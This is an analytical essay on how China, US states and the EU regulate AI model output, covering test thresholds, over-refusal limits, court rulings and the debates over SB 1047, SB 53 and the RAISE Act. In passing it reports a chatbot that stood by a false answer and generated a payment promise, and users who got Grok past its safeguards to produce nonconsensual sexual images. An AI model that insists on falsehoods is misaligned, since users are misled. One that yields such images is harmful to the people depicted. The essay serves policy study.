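Article 4(1) still bans listed content outright. The Chinese original, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, uses the phrase 不得生成, "must not generate", which AGORA's English translation omits. The list covers incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, threats to national security, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". The clause makes no exception for effort, feasibility or the state of the art. The paragraphs on discrimination and accuracy in the same article do refer to "effective measures", so the drafters probably intended the difference.

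An answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller for a toddler is false and harmful in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear that the ban covers it. Article 4(1) describes its list as content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, so a developer could argue that no other law or regulation prohibits an honest mistake about a dose, and that the softer duty of accuracy applies instead.

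Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider responsible as a producer of online information content. Sun and Zeng trace this term to the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, which define producers as people or organisations that create, copy or publish it. They are unsure whether the term fits chatbot providers, because users prompt each answer, whereas a newspaper chooses the sentences it prints. The Measures also require a service agreement that divides rights and duties between provider and user, but Sun and Zeng think a provider cannot use it to shift all of its liability to users.

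Read alone, Article 4(1) puts a developer in breach as soon as one user gets its system to produce one forbidden sentence. Other articles make the consequences milder. Article 14 sets out what a developer must do when it discovers illegal content, which implies that some will appear. For breaches that no other law covers, the penalties in Article 21 start with warnings and orders to correct. As with the "ostensibly absolute" duties in European data protection law, the standard in practice may be closer to very demanding diligence.

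Courts have taken a similar approach to copyright, although Article 4 also says that providers must respect intellectual property. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes cases in which users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, to train models that then generated lookalikes. The courts held the platforms liable for contributing to infringement. In Liang's account, such liability depends on a platform's conduct as well as the output, specifically on whether the platform profits and fails to install reasonable controls, such as filters and a complaints procedure.

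### The national standard's numbers

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 turns the ban on forbidden content into a test threshold. It is based on *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued in February 2024. The standard followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

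CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a full English translation, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and closely follow Article 4(1). Nine concern discrimination, and five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement. Seven concern the rights of other people, including health, reputation and privacy. The last two, seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information or psychological counselling.

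| What the assessor checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions for human markers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
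| Each source of training data, before and after collection | None | Random sample, no size stated | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | None | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The standard leaves the test questions to whoever carries out the assessment. The assessor writes at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others, and updates the question bank at least once a month. A developer assessing itself therefore writes its own test questions, though a regulator or outside evaluator can use the same instructions to build a separate bank.

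The ceiling on refusals guards against over-refusal, meaning a model's refusal of lawful, harmless requests. Without it, a developer could do well on the content test by making its model decline anything political. The bank of questions to answer must therefore cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. The main text is stricter than the test, because it requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. The 5% allowance appears only in an appendix.

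Article 4(1) allows no forbidden answers, but the standard tolerates some failures. Because the pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, those failures can all concern a single subject. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions in a bank concern separatism. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them, and a model that gives forbidden answers to all 25 can still score 97.5%. The refusal test can also miss the problem. If 20 of its 500 questions concern separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them, and a model that refuses everything except those 12 scores 96%.

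The 90% requirement applies to "model-generated content," which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A developer can add filters that block many of the remaining bad answers, so users may see fewer of them than the 90% figure suggests. The standard also requires developers to monitor what users type and to suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal content, but it sets no pass mark for the filtered service.

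The standard sets no accuracy score for an ordinary chatbot. Developers must use technical measures to reduce errors, and the assessor reviews the technical plans to check that they exist. The toddler's painkiller dose would clearly count as a failed answer if the service offered medical information and the dose was grossly wrong. For a general chatbot, it would fail only if the assessor classified it as a danger to someone's health, one of the risks in the fourth group.

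Most of the other requirements are process duties. Developers must train and test the people who label their data, record where the data came from, check the model for backdoors and reassess it after important updates. The assessor checks documents and logs for these steps, and usually finds non-compliance on that part of the assessment if any item is missing.

### A recommended standard and a compulsory filing

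The letters GB stand for "national standard" and the T for "recommended". Under China's Standardization Law, companies must comply with mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. A developer therefore does not break the law merely because its model scores 89%, below the standard's 90% pass rate. That pass rate and the 5% limit for data sources are in the main text, while the refusal rates and the 96% and 98% thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference".

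Article 17 of the Interim Measures gives the standard more force in practice. A service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The draft required this of every public service. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, report that seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the assessment to services that actually have such influence, and the final text does so. The limit may not exempt many public chatbots, since regulators have applied the duty even to websites that pass questions to other companies' models.

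The CAC created the filing system before the Interim Measures, for recommendation algorithms such as those that choose the next video in an app, and later reused it for other technologies. To file, a company describes its service and algorithm and submits a self-assessment report. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies had completed filings and "received approval" to offer their services to the public, according to a report that Sun and Zeng cite. The word "approval" suggests that the procedure works more like a licence than a notification, unlike the reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office.

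GB/T 45654-2025 says in its introduction that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, and its scope lists the authorities among those who may refer to it. A developer that wants to launch therefore has a strong reason to meet the thresholds, even though no statute requires it to. It is less clear how strictly regulators apply each threshold. CSET doubts that the standard's more stringent measures are enforceable, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

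### How a court read the duty of accuracy

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided how much a completed filing and "effective measures" count in a provider's favour when its chatbot gives a false answer. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated that its answer was correct and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Zhejiang newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) reports that the chatbot acknowledged the error only after he pasted in information from the university's website. It then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and he sued there for 9,999 yuan.

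He lost the case, which two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons summarise in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment and the company had not used it to make one. It also rejected strict liability, which applies to products, because it classed the chatbot as a service without standardised, stable and inspectable measures of quality. A few weeks earlier, the national standard had set such measures for forbidden content but not for accuracy.

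The court read the ambiguous words "effective measures" in Article 4(5) as a duty of conduct, not a guarantee of error-free results. The company had to warn users clearly that answers might be wrong and use the technical safeguards that are normal in the industry, and it had done both. The court also counted the company's completed security assessment and filing as evidence of care, so the filing gives a developer some protection in a civil case, though not a formal safe harbour.

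The court said that providers have a stricter duty of review for illegal content. It also expected more of services in areas such as health care, counselling and emotional companionship. The ruling is a weaker guide for the parent in the painkiller example than for a disappointed student, because Liang suffered no actual harm. A family with an injured child could argue that a general warning at the bottom of the screen was not enough, since the court said that answers to professional questions about personal safety need their own conspicuous warnings.

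### Rules for companion services

China returned to outright bans on output in 2026, this time to protect users from psychological harm. The CAC and four other bodies issued rules for "human-like interaction services" on 10 April, effective 15 July. The rules cover AI systems, such as virtual friends and partners, that imitate a person's character and way of speaking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction.

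The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft, released in late 2025, as a move well beyond the earlier focus on content control, and asked whether it would cover only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, if the service does not involve continuing emotional interaction. The rules therefore don't cover most uses of a general-purpose model, but they do apply to a company that builds a virtual girlfriend on one.

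*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains the duties in each article. Article 8 repeats the political list and bans content that encourages, glorifies or even implies suicide or self-harm. It also forbids services from flattering users excessively, making them emotionally dependent or manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. These bans are worded as outcome guarantees, but Latham & Watkins advises that in practice companies must take measures such as filtering output and checking training data. The bans on dependence and manipulation are especially hard to test because compliance depends on how weeks of conversation affect a person.

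Some of the other prohibitions are much easier to verify. A company may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. This ban is absolute, but it covers a feature that the company decides to build, and an inspector can check it by opening an account as a 15-year-old. Companies must also show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use when someone shows signs of addiction. This too is a feature that the company builds and an inspector can check, although the company first has to recognise the signs.

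The rest is mostly process duties, with a few duties to act in an emergency. If the company detects that a user intends suicide, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It must assess safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and it must send each report to the provincial office of the CAC. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious violations can lead to an order to stop the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The penalty thus depends partly on the outcome, but even the maximum fine, about US$30,000, is tiny for a large technology company, so the order to stop the service is the more serious threat.

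Two other recent measures mostly add procedures. Rules on labelling AI-generated content have applied since September 2025. Rules from March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and carry out reviews, with outside experts for certain high-risk projects.

### What regulators have punished

The clearest published penalty under the Interim Measures was for skipping a required procedure, the security assessment. On 15 September 2026, the CAC announced a group of cases, which *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) analyses for companies. A firm in Jiangsu had run two question-answering websites on several other companies' models without the assessment. The local regulator issued a warning, ordered the firm to correct the failure and took action against the staff responsible. It mentioned "content-security risks"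 but cited no forbidden answer. In Sichuan, a regulator took an AI chat and image service offline because it lacked both the required labels and a security assessment.

Regulators also act on output itself. By 2 September 2026, a national campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These totals combine chatbot answers with AI-made material that people posted online, so they are a poor measure of how often developers breach Article 4. Still, the CAC's published examples include platforms whose AI agents, or customised chatbots, had produced sexually explicit dialogue.

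An unlawful answer was enough to bring these platforms a penalty, or at least contributed to one. Elsewhere in the campaign, regulators responded to banned content by demanding better procedures. Beijing's authorities directed platforms to upgrade their review systems to detect new variants of banned material, and Shanghai's pushed platforms to carry out internal audits.

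## Why did US state bills move from limits on risk to published plans?

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, and the state repealed it in March 2026. Both states chose instead to require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with each developer deciding how much risk its framework allows. Opponents of the bans argued that nobody can tell in advance whether a risk is unreasonable, and that safety research is too young for fixed rules, but California's governor gave other reasons for the veto.

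These bills cover "frontier" models, which they define mainly by the computing power used in training. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The bills address mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, so they don't cover harm to a single toddler given the wrong dose of a painkiller. California's legislators dealt with harmful chatbot conversations in separate bills, SB 243 and AB 1064.

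### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Early versions of California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it. Other critics told legislators in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". The bill's standard was "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the required level of confidence among four points on which opponents made false claims.

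In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption and tightening the rest of the bill. Under the existing text, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee warned that this arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release the model, so it proposed a flat prohibition instead. From 2028, the amendments would also have made outside audits compulsory and required developers to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before release.

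The developer's written safety plan still had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

In August, Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout SB 1047. Calvin, writing on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, gave three reasons in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*: models can behave in unexpected ways, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law.

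A developer can offer "reasonable assurance" only if it knows enough about its model, whereas "reasonable care" depends on what it has done. If a developer spends a year on the best available tests and still cannot tell whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, it has probably taken reasonable care but cannot offer reasonable assurance.

That developer might still have been unable to release the model. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the flat ban on release alongside the duty of care. The ban was in effect a limit on risk without a numerical threshold. It differed from an ordinary outcome guarantee because a developer could breach it without any harm occurring, and from a best-efforts duty because it made no exception for a developer that had assessed the risk carefully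 but wrongly.

The bill gave courts four factors for judging a developer's care: the quality of its safety plan, how faithfully it followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good plan was evidence in the developer's favour but did not by itself shield it from liability.

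### The versions compared

The table follows both states' bills in order. Where it gives two penalties, the second is for repeat violations.

| Version | Main duties | What could lead to a penalty | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Plan giving "reasonable assurance"; no release at unreasonable risk; auditor's certificate from 2028 | Any violation | 10%, then 30%, of the model's development cost, excluding labour | Attorney general, advised by a new state division |
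| SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed | "Reasonable care"; no release at unreasonable risk; annual independent audit from 2026 | A violation that causes injury, death, theft or property damage, or imminently threatens public safety | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of computing power for training | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, earlier 2025 version | "Appropriate safeguards"; no deployment at unreasonable risk; annual independent audit | Any violation | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general |
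| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | The same, but with an annual review by the developer instead of an audit | Any violation | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; make no materially false statements | Failure to publish, report or follow the framework, or a false statement | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
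| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Nearly the same as SB 53, plus a statement of ownership | The same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; a new state office for missing ownership statements |

SB 1047's penalties rose with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. A developer that had spent $500 million on computing power could have faced a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm. Under SB 53, the maximum for the same developer is $1 million per violation.

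### Judging a risk before anything has gone wrong

Industry groups attacked even the softened version of SB 1047. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not completely rule out someone later using it to cause critical harm. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The letter quoted eight California members of Congress, who thought it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights.

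CCIA's question has a fairly simple answer in negligence law, where reasonable care has never meant eliminating every risk. Surgeons operate although some patients will die. Under a well-known formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a $3 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an expected loss of $5 million, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. If it only cut the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

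The objection is partly right, because the two cases in the calculation differ only in their probabilities, and nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Negligence courts often lack good numbers too, but they usually have an accident to examine. They can ask whether a particular precaution would have prevented the accident and whether the defendant should have thought of that precaution. Under the release ban, a developer would have had to consider every way its model might contribute to a disaster and judge whether the total risk was acceptable.

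US federal laws on chemicals and consumer goods also refer to "unreasonable risk", but under those laws a specialist agency can investigate a product and make a finding that applies to every manufacturer. Under the state bills, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. The objection therefore counts more against the ban, and against the lack of a specialist regulator to enforce it, than against the duty of reasonable care.

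New York's legislators tried to limit a developer's responsibility for other people's crimes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, attributed harm by another person to a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions address much of CCIA's objection about third parties, but not the problem of estimating the risk.

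### Anthropic's case for punishing disasters

Anthropic proposed a different solution in July 2024. The state should not decide what precautions companies take, Anthropic (2024) argued, but should hold them responsible for actual catastrophes. Its proposal had three parts:

1. Every developer of a model costing more than $100 million to train would publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents.
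2. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly enforce honesty, by punishing companies that published no plan or misrepresented how they followed it.
3. If a catastrophe occurred and a weak plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic mainly argued that state officials might be wrong about which precautions work. It said its own leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety policy, yet applying that policy to a first product launch exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic also argued that developers should share liability for misuse, even though laptop manufacturers do not, because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse, while a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product.

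The proposal came from a company that the bill would have regulated, but Schuett and colleagues support its point about inexperienced regulators, and they also preferred broad principles while safety practices were immature. The proposal is weakest in its third part, which relies on liability. Liability does nothing for people who have already died, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns. SB 1047's release ban was meant to prevent such a catastrophe.

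Wiener adopted many of the changes Anthropic requested, including limits on fining companies before harm occurred. In a second letter, in August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It also warned against relying on transparency alone, because companies could then "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It wanted a harder incentive too, such as stronger liability or regulated insurance. It added that prescriptive rules might make sense later, perhaps in as little as two to three years, meaning from August 2026.

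### A veto on other grounds

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. It also applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not adopt the argument that a developer cannot know whether a risk is unreasonable. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for "clear and enforceable" consequences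 for bad actors.

These reasons do not explain the law he signed a year later. SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used in training, with the same threshold, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also does not distinguish between high-risk and basic uses. It mainly changed what developers have to do, which the veto message had hardly discussed. The opposition of large developers may have mattered more than the message suggests, though the message is not evidence of this.

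The request for evidence did have some influence. Newsom convened a group of academics and industry experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Anthropic (2025), which endorsed SB 53, says the bill puts this approach into practice through disclosure. Published frameworks and incident reports would give legislators some of the evidence they lacked in 2024. In July 2025, however, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in AI's capabilities.

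### What California enacted in 2025

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he described the act as a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework. The act has applied since 1 January 2026.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

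These are process duties, but the duty to follow the framework makes some of a developer's own promises legally binding. In the earlier example, a developer's biological-weapons trial gave a result of 21 percentage points, against a limit of 20 in its framework. If the framework rules out release above the limit, releasing the model breaches SB 53. But a rival with a 40-point limit could release a model with the same result, as it could under the EU's Code. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether the rival had taken enough care could have counted other developers' stricter plans against it. New York's 2025 ban would have let the attorney general challenge the release itself, though the ban set no numerical limit.

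SB 53 also became weaker in its last weeks in the legislature. The late changes, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September 2025, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed risk assessments for models used internally from the public disclosures, so the state receives only confidential summaries of them.

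SB 53 closely resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, with incident reports added and the third part, on liability, left out. Anthropic's endorsement contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That description fits SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown capability better than its duty of reasonable care, which prescribed no particular technique. Anthropic asked for future improvements, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. It did not repeat its call for a stronger incentive than disclosure, although SB 53 allows fines for breaking a published commitment.

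### How New York followed California

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. An earlier Senate version required an annual audit by an independent third party and protected employees who reported dangers. Legislators removed both provisions before they passed the bill in June 2025, leaving the developer to review its own safety plan each year. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* attributes the loss of the audit to the 2026 amendments, but the bill the legislature passed already lacked it.

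The passed version of the RAISE Act still banned deploying a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model committing what would be a crime if a human did it. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. That comparison makes the task sound easier than it was, because a seatbelt law specifies a device that engineers know how to test, while the RAISE Act left developers to work out which safeguards were "appropriate".

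Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole text with one that largely copies SB 53. They removed the ban and the separate duty to implement appropriate safeguards, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) mentions care only in its opening findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and no clause requires them to do so.

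The amendments also changed which incidents a developer must report. Under the 2025 text, the theft of a model's weights counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under the new text, it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. But the rule on false statements became stricter in one respect, since it now covers honest but unreasonable mistakes as well as statements the developer knew to be false or misleading.

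New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amendments also create a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write further rules. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this office as one of the act's main advantages over California's law. The office may require developers to report or publish more, but the act's text does not clearly allow it to restore a limit on risk.

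The act still has one condition for deploying a frontier model. A large developer must first file a statement of its names, addresses and main owners, and pay its share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Even with the ban removed, people injured in a disaster could still sue a developer for negligence, because the RAISE Act leaves duties under other laws intact. A court would then have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, but only after the harm and without SB 1047's list of factors to guide it.

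### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, showed that a legislature could impose a duty of reasonable care on AI developers if it chose a narrower harm. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination" from systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or a home. The law presumed that a developer had taken such care if it had provided the required documents and disclosures, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

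The same best-efforts duty is easier to apply here than to catastrophes. If lending software rejects 40% of qualified applicants from one group and 20% from another, its developer can measure the gap before release, and a court can ask what the developer did about it. Even so, in August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

Texas made liability depend on intent. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI systems with intent to, for example, encourage self-harm or unlawfully discriminate. Unequal results are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The 20-point gap alone would therefore not prove that the lending software's developer had breached the act, even if the developer had never tested the software.

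A rule that depends on the developer's purpose avoids having to decide which risks are unreasonable, but it excludes most of the harms that worried California's and New York's legislators. A developer that releases a dangerous model usually does not want anyone to build a weapon with it. The attorney general also needs evidence of that purpose, such as internal messages or design documents, and must give the developer 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

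### The federal challenge to state laws

President Trump's administration has tried to replace these differing state rules with a single national policy. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override state laws with federal legislation. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley described New York's act as in tension with this effort.

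An executive order or a request to Congress does not repeal a state statute, so both states' laws remain in force unless Congress or the courts intervene, as Cooley advised developers after New York's amendments. The RAISE Act does allow developers to follow a federal standard for reporting incidents, and send the state copies of their reports, if New York's new office finds that standard at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The act has no similar substitute for the duty to publish a framework and follow it, which applies in New York from 1 January 2027.

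## Can a law ban one kind of output from a model that can produce almost anything?

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A further paragraph narrows the ban so much that the developer of a general-purpose image generator has, in effect, a demanding best-efforts duty. Without that paragraph, the ban would look like an outcome guarantee, which the AI Act otherwise avoids. In 2025, California's legislature passed a children's chatbot bill that had no such paragraph, and the governor vetoed it.

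### From the Grok scandal to a ban

Grok is the chatbot xAI built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users got it to produce sexualised images of women and minors without their consent, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors*. A Commission spokesman called the images illegal and "disgusting" on 5 January. Two weeks later, the EU's technology commissioner said a ban on such images could be added to the AI Act, according to Brandstätter and Bertuzzi's *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says* (2026).

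Grok was harder to regulate than an app built for undressing people. A model that can remove a coat from a holiday photo can also remove a shirt, so a legislature cannot ban the ability without banning much of photo editing. The European Union accepts this in recital 12 of the amending regulation and leaves developers free to build the capability. The ban applies when they offer a system to others, and when someone uses it to make the forbidden material.

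Legislators added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package that was meant to simplify the Act and also postponed its high-risk rules. They agreed the final text in May, and the European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The speed drew criticism even from groups that wanted action against such images. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now and other organisations, points out that Article 112 of the Act already provided a procedure for adding prohibitions, which would have allowed proper consultation, particularly with the communities affected.

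### How paragraph 1a narrows the ban

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) bans offering or using an AI system that generates, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing that person's intimate parts or showing that person in sexually explicit activities. Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. This second ban applies even when no victim is identifiable, and it has no exception for consent. It does allow a "without right" defence under national law. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that this defence can cover some criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems.

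The ban on intimate images does not cover every kind of image that prompted it. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and Recital 12 excludes realistic partial nudity if no intimate part is visible. A stranger's photo altered to show her in a bikini can therefore fall outside the ban, however humiliating it is. The ban also excludes cartoonish and physically impossible bodies.

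Paragraph 1a then limits both points. A developer breaches them only in one of two situations:

1. Generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

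Under the second test, a single bad image does not prove a breach. If a user of a photo editor gets one nude image of a real person in 5,000 attempts and can never repeat it, the outcome is hardly reproducible. A prompt circulating on a forum that works one time in three makes the outcome clearly reproducible, and the developer can foresee it once someone reports the prompt, if not before. The developer could then defend itself only by showing that its safeguards were adequate and that it dealt with the report.

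A user of an AI system, whom the Act calls a "deployer", breaches the ban only by using the system in order to make the forbidden material, so an accidental nude image doesn't count. Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for that purpose. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate probably falls outside the Act. Criminal law may still apply, as recital 15 notes.

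### What makes a safeguard "adequate"

Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and detecting users who abuse the service. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they both align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output "in each specific case".

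The first condition concerns what the developer did, and the second concerns what it achieved. If a developer installs the best filters available but testers still obtain a forbidden image in 400 of 1,000 attempts, it meets the first condition but surely not the second. A rival whose cheap filter lets through five in 1,000 has a better case on results, but may fall short of the state of the art if other companies' filters let through only one.

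The second condition works like a test threshold but gives no number. If a system fails on five in every 1,000 requests for forbidden images, a service that receives 200,000 such requests a month would produce 1,000 of those images. The regulation does not settle whether the proportion or the total determines if the reduction is sufficient. It also leaves the meaning of "in each specific case" open. If a case is a particular AI system, the developer can rely on an average failure rate, but if it is a particular kind of request, one prompt that reliably defeats the filters could be enough for a breach.

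Paragraph 1a of the article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output, while recital 12 accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so a strict court could demand more than recital 12 does. Recital 14 makes that less likely. It describes the ban as proportionate partly because developers of systems not intended for such material need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures.

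The second test is therefore a best-efforts duty rather than a guarantee, although results matter more than they usually do under such a duty. It is stricter than the duty to "mitigate" systemic risks under Article 55, because a developer has to show that its measures worked to some degree.

### An app built to undress people

A site that advertises that it can undress anyone falls under the first test, because the Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by its developer's promotional material. If the site renames itself an "outfit editor", it probably falls under the second test instead. In either case, its best defence is consent, because the ban does not cover nude images if the person shown has agreed to them. For systems intended to make intimate images, recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

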